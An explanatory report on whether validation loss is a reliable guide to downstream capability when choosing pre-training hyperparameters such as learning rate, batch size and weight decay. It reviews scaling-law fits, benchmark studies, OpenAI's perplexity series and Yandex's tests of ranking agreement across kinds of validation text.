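# Whether validation loss is a reliable guide to capability when choosing pre-training hyperparameters for language models

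## What validation loss measures and how it is used to set hyperparameters

Validation loss is a language model's average error when it predicts text it was not trained on. The model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token by training on billions or trillions of tokens of web pages, code, books and other text. This produces a base model. In fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on a smaller, targeted dataset, such as instructions with answers.

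Before pre-training starts, developers must choose the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and data mixture. Trying many combinations at full size is too expensive, so developers train small proxy models and use the settings with the lowest validation loss for the large run. This assumes that those settings also produce the model with the greatest downstream capability, meaning the best performance on tasks other than next-token prediction. Some researchers find that validation loss is a good guide to capability, some that it is a good guide only on well-chosen validation text, and others that it cannot rank models of the same size at all.

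### Cross-entropy, perplexity and bits per byte

The error that validation loss averages is cross-entropy. For a text of T tokens x₁ … x_T it is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

that is, the mean over all positions of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The unit is the nat. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, turns nats into bits.

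If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their losses are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079 nats, and the mean loss is 1.386 nats per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss, here 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens. Log-perplexity is therefore another name for the loss. In bits, the three losses are 1, 2 and 3, with a mean of 2 bits per token. If a token covers four bytes of text on average, that is 0.5 bits per byte. Tokens in real English text are a little longer on average. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) gives about 4.73 bytes per token for one common tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

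Researchers use bits per byte to compare models with different tokenizers, which split the same text into different numbers of tokens, but the comparison is imperfect. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte is the product of tokens per byte and bits per token, and that the two factors do not cancel. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a larger vocabulary needs more bits per token but fewer tokens. On English web text the product was lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000, so one untrained model could score better than another because of vocabulary size alone. This does not matter when a developer is choosing a learning rate, because all the candidates share one tokenizer. Loss, perplexity and bits per byte then rise and fall together, so they rank the candidates in the same order.

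The choice of text matters more. Developers usually use a training-mixture validation set, which is text set aside from the same mixture as the training data. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) set aside about 838 million tokens in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, a study for a European consortium that builds open language models. Other developers assemble a separate collection. The validation set for OLMo 3, an open model, holds 18,523 documents from web crawls, books, scientific papers, Reddit, code and Wikipedia, according to *Byte Language Models* (2026).

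Some developers use the training loss, smoothed over many steps, instead of validation loss. This is defensible when the model sees each token only once, because the loss on each batch then comes from text the model has not yet learned from. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng et al., 2025), a large study by the Chinese company StepFun, compared the two on a grid of runs and found that both were lowest at the same learning rate and batch size.

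### The hyperparameters

The learning rate sets how far the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters, moves them at each update. Learning-rate decay lowers that rate during the run, either along a smooth curve or in a final phase after a long constant stretch. Batch size is the amount of text, in tokens or sequences of tokens, that the optimizer averages over for each update. Weight decay pulls the parameters slightly towards zero at each update, which keeps them from growing large. The data mixture is the share of training tokens that comes from each source, such as web text, code and mathematics. StepFun's baseline mixture, for instance, was about 80% English web text and under 5% code.

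These settings interact, so developers cannot tune them one at a time. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the gradient and usually tolerates a higher learning rate. The best weight decay depends on both. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) used the ratio B/(ηλD), where B is the batch size, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the number of training tokens. The ratio is roughly the fraction of the run that still shapes the final parameters, since weight decay shrinks the effect of earlier updates. They found that, for a fixed model and dataset, the best weight decay grows in proportion to the batch size.

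### From a grid of small models to a full-size run

If the training data grow in step with the parameters, computation grows with the square of model size, so small runs take disproportionately little compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one run of a billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. The OpenEuroLLM study shows how developers use this saving in compute.

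Ajroldi and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens. For each model size and token budget, they tried at least 15 combinations of learning rate (five values from 0.00025 to 0.004) and batch size (seven values from 16 to 1,024 sequences). Each combination needed its own learning-rate decay, and the decay phases took up about 79% of the computation. Without them, the researchers would have chosen the wrong learning rate, because the best one after decay was up to four times higher than the best one before it.

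The next step is to fit a loss surface to each pair's results, a function that gives the loss for any learning rate η and batch size b:

L(η, b) = β₀ + β₁η + β₂η² + β₃b + β₄b² + β₅ηb

Ordinary least squares gives the six coefficients. The fitted surface fills the gaps between grid points and averages out some of the randomness that comes from the order of the data and the initial parameters. A quadratic is a reasonable choice because the slope is zero at a minimum, so the first term that matters in a Taylor expansion there is the quadratic one. Lourie, He and Cho (2025) tested this in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* with 1,024 runs of a 33-million-parameter language model and as many runs in each of two other settings. A quadratic plus random noise fit the results well across a third to a half of the search space, but the surface was more complicated further out.

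The lowest point of the surface gives the best learning rate and batch size for one model size and one budget. Plotted on logarithmic axes, these minima fall close to straight lines, and a straight line on logarithmic axes is a power law. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, Ajroldi and colleagues obtained

η* = 0.371 × N^−0.417 × D^0.086
b* = 0.000099 × N^0.145 × D^0.460

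A developer puts the size and budget of the planned run into these formulas to get the settings. To test the formulas, the OpenEuroLLM team left the 1.7-billion-parameter model out of the fit. The predictions differed from the minimum of that model's own fitted surface by an average of 28% for the learning rate and 10% for the batch size. Yandex followed the same procedure with proxy models of about 5 and 10 billion parameters (*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, 2026).

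The hyperparameter search has to be dense, especially for the smallest models. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried only 4 or 16 configurations at each model size, they could not reliably recover the relation between size and loss; they needed 256 for an accurate fit. Loss is less sensitive to hyperparameters in larger models. In their random searches, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

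### The published fits and the convexity claim

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published one of the best-known fits. It trained models at eight compute budgets, with about ten combinations of model size and data at each, and expressed the best batch size and learning rate as functions of total computation C, in arithmetic operations. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the formulas. StepFun treated model size and token budget as separate variables in a much larger study, training 3,700 models over nearly a million GPU-hours. In its formula, the Step Law, the best batch size depends only on the token budget. A third fit, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, uses only model size and assumes 20 training tokens per parameter.

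The last column below gives the result of each formula for a model with one billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, assuming C is six operations per parameter per token.

| Fit | Best learning rate | Best batch size | Learning rate at 1B parameters, 100B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.3118 × C^−0.125 | 0.292 × C^0.327 tokens | 0.0008 |
| Li and colleagues (StepFun) | 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307 | 0.58 × D^0.571 tokens | 0.0016 |
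| Porian and colleagues | 3.7 × N^−0.36 | 0.00037 × N^0.703 sequences | 0.0021 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 0.371 × N^−0.417 × D^0.086 | 0.000099 × N^0.145 × D^0.460 sequences | 0.0006 |

The recommendations differ by a factor of nearly four. Ajroldi and colleagues attribute such differences to datasets, architectures and training configurations, and doubt that a fit from one set-up transfers well to another. StepFun isolated one cause, the learning rate at the end of the schedule. StepFun's schedule lowers it to a fixed 0.00001, while many others lower it to a tenth of its peak, which makes the best learning rate appear smaller. The set-up can even reverse a trend, since the best learning rate rises slightly with the token budget if the batch size can grow too, but falls if the batch size stays fixed.

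StepFun tested its formula, the Step Law, on 120 runs that it had kept out of the fit, using a one-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The predicted settings gave a loss 0.09% above the best in the grid, compared with 0.93% for DeepSeek's formula. The Step Law also stayed within 0.25% of the best loss on three other data mixtures, one of them 57% code. These results compare only loss, so they don't show how the same runs would have compared on benchmarks.

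Li and colleagues also claimed that the loss surface is convex in learning rate and batch size, meaning that it curves upward everywhere. Any local minimum of a convex surface is also the global one, so a search cannot get stuck at a worse point. Lingle, in *Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size*, tested the claim independently on a larger model, with 4.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. He held the batch size near its predicted optimum of about 2 million tokens and swept the learning rate from 2^−14 to 2^−9.5. The loss fell steadily to a single minimum at 2^−12, about 0.00024, and then rose steadily. The curve was not convex, however, because it bent the wrong way between 2^−12 and 2^−11. The selection procedure depends on there being a single minimum, which this sweep found, though one sweep along one axis is a limited test.

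The same series of posts gives more reason for concern about the final extrapolation. Lingle fitted power laws on models of up to 368 million parameters and compared the forecast learning rate with the true optimum at 4.7 billion. The forecast was off by a factor of about four for architectures like those of Llama and Qwen 3, and by about ten for one like Gemma 3's. Only a simpler design, close to that of the first OLMo model, gave a close forecast, 0.0003 against a true optimum of 0.00024. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) proposes replacing the power law with a neural network that learns from the logs of past runs to predict loss from the full configuration. Developers using this method still choose hyperparameters by minimising loss.

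StepFun's project page also describes the bottom of the bowl as broad and flat, so many combinations of learning rate and batch size reach almost the same loss. A small error in the formula therefore raises the loss very little. But loss also barely distinguishes between settings near the optimum, so it would not reveal any difference in capability between them.

### Benchmark scores, and why developers use loss instead

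Researchers measure downstream capability with benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with known answers. They score a model by its accuracy, the share of items it gets right, or by the likelihood of the correct answer, which is the probability the model gives to that answer, usually expressed as a logarithm.

An item from ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions, shows the difference between likelihood and accuracy. It asks which piece of safety equipment keeps mold spores out of the respiratory system, and the options are safety goggles, a breathing mask, rubber gloves and a lead apron. Suppose a model gives the mask a probability of 0.30 and the goggles 0.35. If a better learning rate raises the mask to 0.34 and the goggles stay at 0.35, the likelihood of the correct answer improves but the model still gets the question wrong. A further, smaller increase to 0.36 makes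 its answer right. Likelihood therefore changes with any shift in the mask's probability, while accuracy changes only when the model's top choice does.

Evaluators can list a multiple-choice question's options in the prompt and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, or leave the options out and compare the probabilities of the answers' full text. The choice of format can change the score more than the choice of model does. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral-7B, a base model, on the harder ARC-Challenge questions. It scored 50.1% with the answer text and 72.4% with the letters, while GPT-NeoX-20B scored 38.0% with the answer text and 26.6% with the letters. Where a model must write out a solution, as in mathematics or programming, accuracy is the share of problems it solves, and likelihood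 is measured on a reference solution.

The likelihood of a correct answer is the same kind of quantity as validation loss, computed on the answer alone, so the two should move together. Accuracy is less closely tied to likelihood. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on a correct multiple-choice answer, in bits, into the loss from giving one of the listed options at all, from choosing the right one among them, and from spelling it in one particular way. Accuracy depends only on the choice, so a model can lower its loss on benchmark text just by becoming surer of the format. Across 85 tokenizers, they found only weak correlations between bits per byte on a benchmark's own text and the score on that benchmark. The strongest was −0.30, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their models differed in tokenizer, which mostly affects the loss from format, so the figure does not carry over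 directly to models that differ in learning rate.

Given a choice, developers still tune on loss, for practical reasons. Measuring it takes little compute, because the model reads the validation text once, with no answers to generate or grade. Every token also counts as a measurement. The OpenEuroLLM set has hundreds of millions of tokens, while ARC-Challenge has about 1,200 questions and a margin of error near 3 points. Loss is also smooth, and it responds to changes in models too small to score much better than guessing on benchmarks. It varies little from run to run. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) reports training five 25-million-parameter models from different random seeds for each of several methods, and the largest standard deviation in final loss was 0.0061 bits per byte.

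### Three meanings of "reliable guide"

Arguments over whether validation loss is a reliable guide often run together three different claims.

There is good evidence that validation loss predicts capability across models of different sizes. Larger models trained on more data have lower loss and higher benchmark scores, so a plot across sizes will nearly always show a strong relation. Ajroldi and colleagues took the lowest-loss model at each size and budget and found that its error on a suite of benchmarks fell steadily as compute grew. This result cannot settle a choice between two learning rates for the same model, because the large differences between sizes can hide a weak relation between loss and benchmark scores among models of one size.

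A developer tuning hyperparameters needs loss only to rank settings correctly at a fixed model size and token budget. Ranking agreement measures how closely the order of a set of models by loss matches their order by benchmark score. One simple version counts the pairs of models that loss and benchmark scores put in the same order, with half of the pairs expected to match by chance.

An even narrower claim is that the setting with the lowest loss also has the best score. Loss and score can rank the settings similarly overall but disagree on the best one, or rank them differently overall but agree on it, as an invented example with four settings shows.

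| Setting | Validation loss | Score on benchmark X | Score on benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.10 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| B | 2.11 | 62.5 | 55.0 |
| C | 2.13 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| D | 2.20 | 55.0 | 61.0 |

On benchmark X, validation loss ranks five of the six pairs correctly, but a developer who chooses setting A misses the best model. On benchmark Y, it ranks only three of the six correctly, no better than chance, but setting A is still the right choice.

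A developer who picks the setting with the lowest validation loss gives up benchmark points if another setting in the search would have scored higher. If s(h) is the benchmark score under setting h, this shortfall is the highest s(h) in the search minus s(h) at the lowest-loss setting. In the example, it is 1.5 points on benchmark X and zero on benchmark Y. The shortfall isn't affected by mistakes in ranking settings that nobody would pick, and it stays small when loss misorders settings of nearly equal capability. A single set of runs tends to overstate the shortfall because the top score in a search is partly luck. The shortfall also depends on whether the developer measures s before or after fine-tuning, since the setting that makes the best base model may not make the best fine-tuned model.

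## The case that lower validation loss means a more capable model

The shortfall is zero if a model's benchmark error depends only on its validation loss and rises whenever the loss rises. Researchers who trust loss think language models nearly meet this condition.

The text a model learns to predict includes worked arithmetic with the answers, and programs whose later lines depend on what the earlier lines do. To give a high probability to the correct token after "17 × 6 =", a model must either have memorised the product or be able to multiply. A model that predicts a broad sample of text better should therefore have more of the knowledge and skill that benchmarks test. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, describes most techniques for building AI systems as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large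 corpus. He also treats prediction and compression as equivalent. A model with a loss of 2 bits per token can encode text in about 2 bits per token, and encoding it in fewer bits requires finding more regularities in the text.

The argument needs experimental support, because loss averages over every token while a benchmark depends on only a few. A model could lower its loss by getting better at predicting punctuation and web page boilerplate without getting better at arithmetic.

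### A law linking loss to benchmark error

The first systematic test, which appeared as a preprint in 2024, was *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* by Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025). They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three datasets called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. The number of training tokens per parameter ranged from 5 to 640. About 20 is close to compute-optimal, meaning that it gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. They measured validation loss on text from C4 and averaged the models' error, the share of items answered wrongly, over 17 benchmarks. Average error followed a smooth curve in loss:

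Err(L) = ε − k × exp(−γL)

Here L is the validation loss and Err(L) is the average error of a model with that loss. The constant ε is the error that the curve approaches as loss grows, so it is roughly the error of a model that has learned nothing useful. The constant k sets how far below ε the error can fall, and γ sets how sharply error responds to a change in loss. Gadre and colleagues estimated all three constants from their runs. Since perplexity, PP, is the exponential of loss, the law is also a power law in perplexity, Err = ε − k × PP^−γ.

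A simple case shows why the curve might have this shape. Suppose a task requires an answer of ℓ tokens, all of which must be right. If the model's average loss on those tokens is L, it gives the whole answer a probability of exp(−ℓL), so its expected error is 1 − exp(−ℓL), which is the law with ε = 1, k = 1 and γ = ℓ. Real benchmarks mix long answers, short answers and multiple choice, and the loss on their answers is not the loss on web text, so Gadre and colleagues left the constants free.

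With k and γ positive, error always falls when loss falls, and the same drop in loss reduces error more when the loss is already low. For example, with invented constants of ε = 0.9, k = 5 and γ = 1, lowering the loss from 3.5 to 3.4 cuts the error by about 1.6 percentage points, from 74.9% to 73.3%, while lowering it from 2.5 to 2.4 cuts the error by about 4.3 points, from 49.0% to 44.6%.

Gadre and colleagues used the law to forecast the benchmark error of expensive runs from cheap ones. They first needed a forecast of loss. A standard formula for it adds a term for model size N and a term for the number of training tokens D to an irreducible loss E:

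L(N, D) = E + A × N^−α + B × D^−α

They rewrote this in terms of computation, C = 6ND, and tokens per parameter, M = D/N. With p = α/2, it becomes

L(C, M) = E + (a × M^p + b × M^−p) × C^−p

where a and b are A and B multiplied by 6^p. They fitted this formula to five small runs, fitted the error law to the same five plus a run with 1.4 billion parameters, and then chained the two. The computation and tokens per parameter of a planned run gave its loss, and the loss gave its benchmark error.

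The two runs used to test the forecasts needed far more computation than any in the fits. One trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens, and the other trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 900 billion tokens. The forecast of loss was off by 0.7% of the true value in each case. The forecast of average benchmark error was off by 0.05% for the larger model and 3.6% for the smaller one.

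The 0.05% error makes the method look more accurate than it is. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter run out of the error fit, the forecast for the same 6.9-billion-parameter model was off by 10.64%. The law was also far less accurate on individual benchmarks than on the average of all 17. The table gives the relative forecasting errors for 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on each dataset.

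| Training data | Average of 17 benchmarks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 28.96% | 15.01% | 16.80% | 79.58% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.21% | 14.39% | 8.44% | 25.73% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.06% | 16.55% | 1.92% | 81.96% |

Averaging hides these misses because a forecast that is too high on one benchmark offsets one that is too low on another. An accurate average may be enough for a developer who cares about general ability, but the law is a weak guide to a particular skill, even across large differences in scale.

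The design of the experiment also limits what it can show about hyperparameters. Before training the 104 models, Gadre and colleagues searched a grid of 435 small ones. They varied width, depth, attention heads, warm-up and batch size, fixed the learning rate at 0.003, and kept only configurations whose loss was close to the best for the computation they used. Every model used to fit the law therefore had settings already chosen for low loss. The law describes how error changes as such models grow and see more data, and the experiment did not compare good learning rates with bad ones.

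A rival approach fits benchmark accuracy directly to training computation, which avoids choosing a validation text or assuming that loss tracks accuracy. Gadre and colleagues cite work by Owen (2024) on how the benchmark scores of many public models scale, but object that those models also differ in architecture, training code, optimisation and data. A more basic problem for choosing hyperparameters is that the candidates all have the same size and token budget, so they use the same computation and get the same forecast, even though their losses differ.

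### Different routes to the same loss

The models of Gadre and colleagues mostly reached a lower loss by being larger or training on more new text. If loss captures what matters about a model, how the model reached that loss should not matter. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) tested this in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* with models trained repeatedly on the same text or on paraphrases of it.

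They were studying what developers can do when they have more computation than new text. Their formula for loss counts each extra token as a fraction of a new one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + w × D′)^β

D is the number of new tokens, D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, and w, between 0 and 1, is the value of a repeated or paraphrased token relative to a new one. They found that w shrinks as models grow and as D′ increases, so the benefit of adding these tokens levels off.

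The models had 14 million to 600 million parameters and trained on 30 million to 30 billion new tokens, plus up to 120 billion extra ones. For the paraphrases, a small language model rewrote each document up to 16 times in styles such as question-and-answer or a table. Qin and colleagues searched over four learning rates and five weight decays at two model sizes, chose the settings with the lowest validation loss, and searched nearby settings at the other sizes. The validation text was 5 million documents from Dolma 3, which also supplied the training data, so this was a training-mixture validation set.

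Qin and colleagues then compared validation loss, in bits per byte, with benchmark results. Small models score close to chance on GSM8K, TriviaQA and HumanEval, which test mathematics, trivia and programming, so the researchers measured the models' loss on the correct answers, also in bits per byte. On LAMBADA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, RACE and SQuAD, which small models can partly solve, they measured accuracy. In both cases the runs fell on a single curve. A small model trained on a lot of text and a larger one trained repeatedly on a little text scored about the same if they had the same loss. The plots for individual benchmarks also each showed one steadily rising or falling curve, whereas Gadre and colleagues found large errors when forecasting results on individual tasks.

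Qin and colleagues conclude that validation loss is a "sufficient statistic" for downstream capability, meaning that once you know a model's loss, its size and training method give no further information about its benchmark scores. This is the strongest published version of the position. If it held exactly, comparing any two models by loss would be as good as comparing them by benchmark scores.

The accuracy results support the claim better than the results in bits per byte, which are themselves a next-token loss. The paper also doesn't report how far the runs scatter around the curve. Scatter too small to see on a plot spanning models from 14 million to 600 million parameters could still be larger than the effect of switching between two learning rates. The sweep does provide some evidence about hyperparameters, because models on the curve had quite different weight decays. The best value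 rose with the number of repetitions, up to 1.6 for the 30-million-parameter model. But these values were again chosen because they gave the lowest loss.

### Recipes chosen by loss before anyone saw a benchmark

Researchers who look at benchmarks while they work can unintentionally keep only the changes that improve both loss and benchmark scores. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* by developing their training methods entirely on validation loss. They ran benchmarks only at the end of the project, after choosing the best methods.

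The goal was to train the best possible model on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. The usual approach of repeating the data and using a bigger model soon led to overfitting, in which models memorised the training text and got worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Tuning weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes over the data fixed this. The best weight decay for the largest models was 3.2, over 30 times the usual 0.1. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

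Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. This lowered the estimated limit to 3.17, compared with 3.75 for the best result without the tuned regularisation. They also trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mix of the real text and text generated by an ensemble of eight such models. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the real text alone.

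Kim and colleagues ran the benchmarks, PIQA, SciQ and ARC-Easy, only at the end, and models with lower validation loss had lower average error. The best ensemble beat the best model without the tuned regularisation by more than 9% on average. This is good evidence that lower validation loss means a more capable model, because most of the gain came from the kind of changes developers make when they tune hyperparameters, and Kim and colleagues could not have selected those changes for their effect on the benchmarks.

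They also tried their methods on Llama 3.2 3B, an existing base model, by training it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Its average score on three mathematics benchmarks was 24.3% before this training and 30.6% after it with the reference hyperparameters. A smaller batch size raised the score to 34.5%, and passing over the data more than once raised it to 35.8%. An ensemble of eight such models reached 40.6%, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens of the same dataset. Higher weight decay, which had been essential for training on a small dataset from scratch, did not help here.

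In the same project, Kim and colleagues found that the hyperparameters that gave a single model the lowest loss did not give the best ensemble. Ensembles did better when each member trained for more passes with less weight decay, even though this made every member slightly worse on its own. Choosing hyperparameters for the ensemble lowered the estimated limit on loss for 300-million-parameter members from 3.34 to 3.27. Validation loss was still the right measure, but only when they measured it on the finished ensemble.

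### Models of the same size

A developer choosing hyperparameters has to compare models of the same size, and less of the evidence covers that case. Among the 300-million-parameter models of Kim and colleagues, for example, those trained partly on generated text had a lower loss than all the others and also did better on the benchmarks. The best of them beat the model without tuned regularisation by about 7%. However, the differences in loss were large, at around 0.2 nats or more.

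A study of data augmentation provides a closer test. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens of web text, about a fortieth of the compute-optimal amount. With ordinary training, validation loss reached its lowest point on the 16th pass over the data and then rose, as happens when a model repeats a small dataset too often. They tried to delay this by changing the training text slightly on each pass, in three ways:

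- replacing some input tokens with random ones, while still asking the model to predict the original text
- reversing half of the training sequences, so that the model learned to predict from right to left
- sometimes asking for a token up to five places ahead instead of the next one, which they call offset prediction

Every model was evaluated on ordinary next-token prediction. All the models had the same size, data and optimiser settings, so the eight that were benchmarked differed only in the augmentation and in when training stopped. The accuracy below is the mean over five benchmarks.

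| Augmentation | Validation loss | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% random tokens, right-to-left and offset | 3.792 | 42.9% |
| Right-to-left and offset | 3.824 | 42.1% |
| 15% random tokens | 3.826 | 42.5% |
| Offset | 3.870 | 43.3% |
| 15% random tokens and right-to-left | 3.884 | 41.2% |
| 15% random tokens and offset | 3.909 | 41.2% |
| Right-to-left | 3.910 | 42.5% |
| None | 4.000 | 41.0% |

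All seven augmented models had a lower loss and a higher mean accuracy than the baseline. Among the seven, the model with the lowest loss came second on accuracy, and the most accurate model had only the fourth-lowest loss. Of the 28 pairs of models in the table, 19 have the same order by loss as by accuracy, 7 have the opposite order, and 2 are ties. Without the baseline, 12 of 21 pairs have the same order and 7 have the opposite order, which is not much better than chance. Still, the model with the lowest loss was only 0.4 points less accurate than the best model.

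These numbers are weak evidence for either side, because the models could barely do the tasks. Three of the benchmarks offer two options per question and two offer four, so guessing would give a mean of about 40%, and the baseline scored one point above that. On PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, six of the seven augmented models did worse than the baseline. Much of the variation in the mean comes from COPA, which has only 100 questions and where scores ranged from 50% to 60%. Without COPA, all eight means lie between 38.4% and 39.7%, and one augmented model falls just below the baseline. Even the agreement on the baseline could be luck, since the baseline would come last of eight models about one time in eight if augmentation made no difference to accuracy.

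Chen and colleagues accept that scores at this scale are too noisy to rank methods finely, and they use accuracy only as supporting evidence. They found that a 0.05 difference in loss corresponded to a difference of only one or two points in mean accuracy. It is therefore unclear whether loss or the benchmarks misorder close competitors. To find out, researchers would need models good enough for the benchmarks to separate them.

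### Frontier models

In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed sample of its own source code. Pachocki matched levels of this loss to abilities. He associated GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 with fluent conversation (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*). GPT-4 reached about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, 2026, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*).

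In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimate that log-perplexity in the series fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Two broad indices of capability show no such acceleration, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively explains the gap by suggesting that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's models became more capable, and attributes most of that progress to training after pre-training and the shift to reasoning models.

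In Ivanov's fit over 19 open-weight reasoning models, release date and the base model's log-perplexity together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90). But scores still rose with release date among models of equal perplexity, so loss alone did not determine them. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic in December 2026, called loss an excellent research tool but listed drawbacks to using it as the basis for the limits on AI development that Pachocki had proposed.

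### The range of the evidence

Most of these comparisons are between models that differ widely in size, data or date. The largest model in the study by Gadre and colleagues has about 600 times as many parameters as the smallest. In the study by Qin and colleagues, the ratio is about 40, and OpenAI's series covers four years of development. A close fit over such a range is weak evidence that loss ranks similar models correctly.

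The final candidates in a hyperparameter search usually have similar validation losses. On StepFun's test runs, the settings from its own formula and from DeepSeek's gave losses less than 1% apart, while the losses of Chen and colleagues' eight models span about 5%. The evidence is therefore good that a large drop in validation loss makes a base model better on average across benchmarks, including when the drop comes from better-tuned weight decay, but it is much weaker for the small differences that decide most searches.

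## The case that loss is a good guide only on the right validation text

Validation loss depends on the text a developer measures it on. The usual validation text is held out from the training mixture, and loss on it may rank closely matched candidates badly even where loss on other text would rank them well. Several groups therefore still choose hyperparameters by loss but look for text on which loss tracks the abilities they want.

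Most researchers who fit scaling laws still ignore the issue. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026), for example, fits learning-rate and batch-size laws to loss surfaces and checks them against the settings with the lowest loss. The most direct evidence that the choice of text matters comes from Yandex, which began in the same way and then checked its predictions against benchmarks.

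### A batch size that failed a benchmark test

Yandex's AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base is a mixture-of-experts model. It passes each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so it uses about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for any one token. The main stage of its pre-training covered 17.5 trillion tokens. To choose the learning rate and batch size, Yandex first trained proxy models on 100 billion to 600 billion tokens and measured their loss on a validation set drawn from the training mixture. The resulting law gave a learning rate of 0.00051 for a batch of 33 million tokens.

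The team found only one public formula to compare this with, from the developers of the Laguna model, which gives a learning rate of 0.00016 at the same batch size. Laguna's learning rate stays constant for much of the run, whereas Yandex lowers it linearly from the start, so the team doubled Laguna's figure to 0.00032 as a rough correction. The gap was still large, although differences in data and architecture could explain it.

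The team then tested the predicted batch size on runs of 2 trillion tokens. If a batch size is close to the best one, halving it and adjusting the learning rate should not improve the model. One run used 16 million tokens per batch and a learning rate of 0.00078, and the other used 8 million and 0.00055. The mean benchmark score was 63.98% with the larger batch and 64.44% with the smaller one. The smaller batch did significantly better on ten of the 59 benchmarks and significantly worse on one.

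Yandex used a significance threshold of 0.05 without correcting for the number of tests. About three of the 59 tests would pass by luck, split roughly evenly between the two batch sizes, but ten passed in one direction. However, all 59 benchmarks scored the same two models, and Yandex did not repeat either run, so a lucky run would raise many scores at once. The result is reasonable grounds for doubting the law, and Yandex concluded only that the batch size was too large, the learning rate was wrong, or both.

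### Ranking agreement on four kinds of text

To find out whether the formula or the validation text was the cause, Yandex ranked a set of models by validation loss and by mean score on a suite of benchmarks. It repeated the comparison with loss on benchmark data, on web documents from relevant domains, and on code.

| Validation text | Ranking agreement with benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Training-mixture validation set | 42% |
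| Selected web documents | 87% |
| Selected benchmark data | 93% |
| Selected code | 94% |

Yandex does not define ranking agreement or say how many models it ranked, and both affect what 42% means. If the figure is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, loss on the training mixture did slightly worse than the 50% expected by chance. But with only ten models, two-thirds of random orderings would score between about 38% and 62%, so 42% would be indistinguishable from chance. The figure could also be a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Chance would then be zero, and a tau of 0.42 would mean that 71% of pairs were in the same order. That would make the training-mixture set a mediocre guide but not a useless one. The selected texts did far better on either reading.

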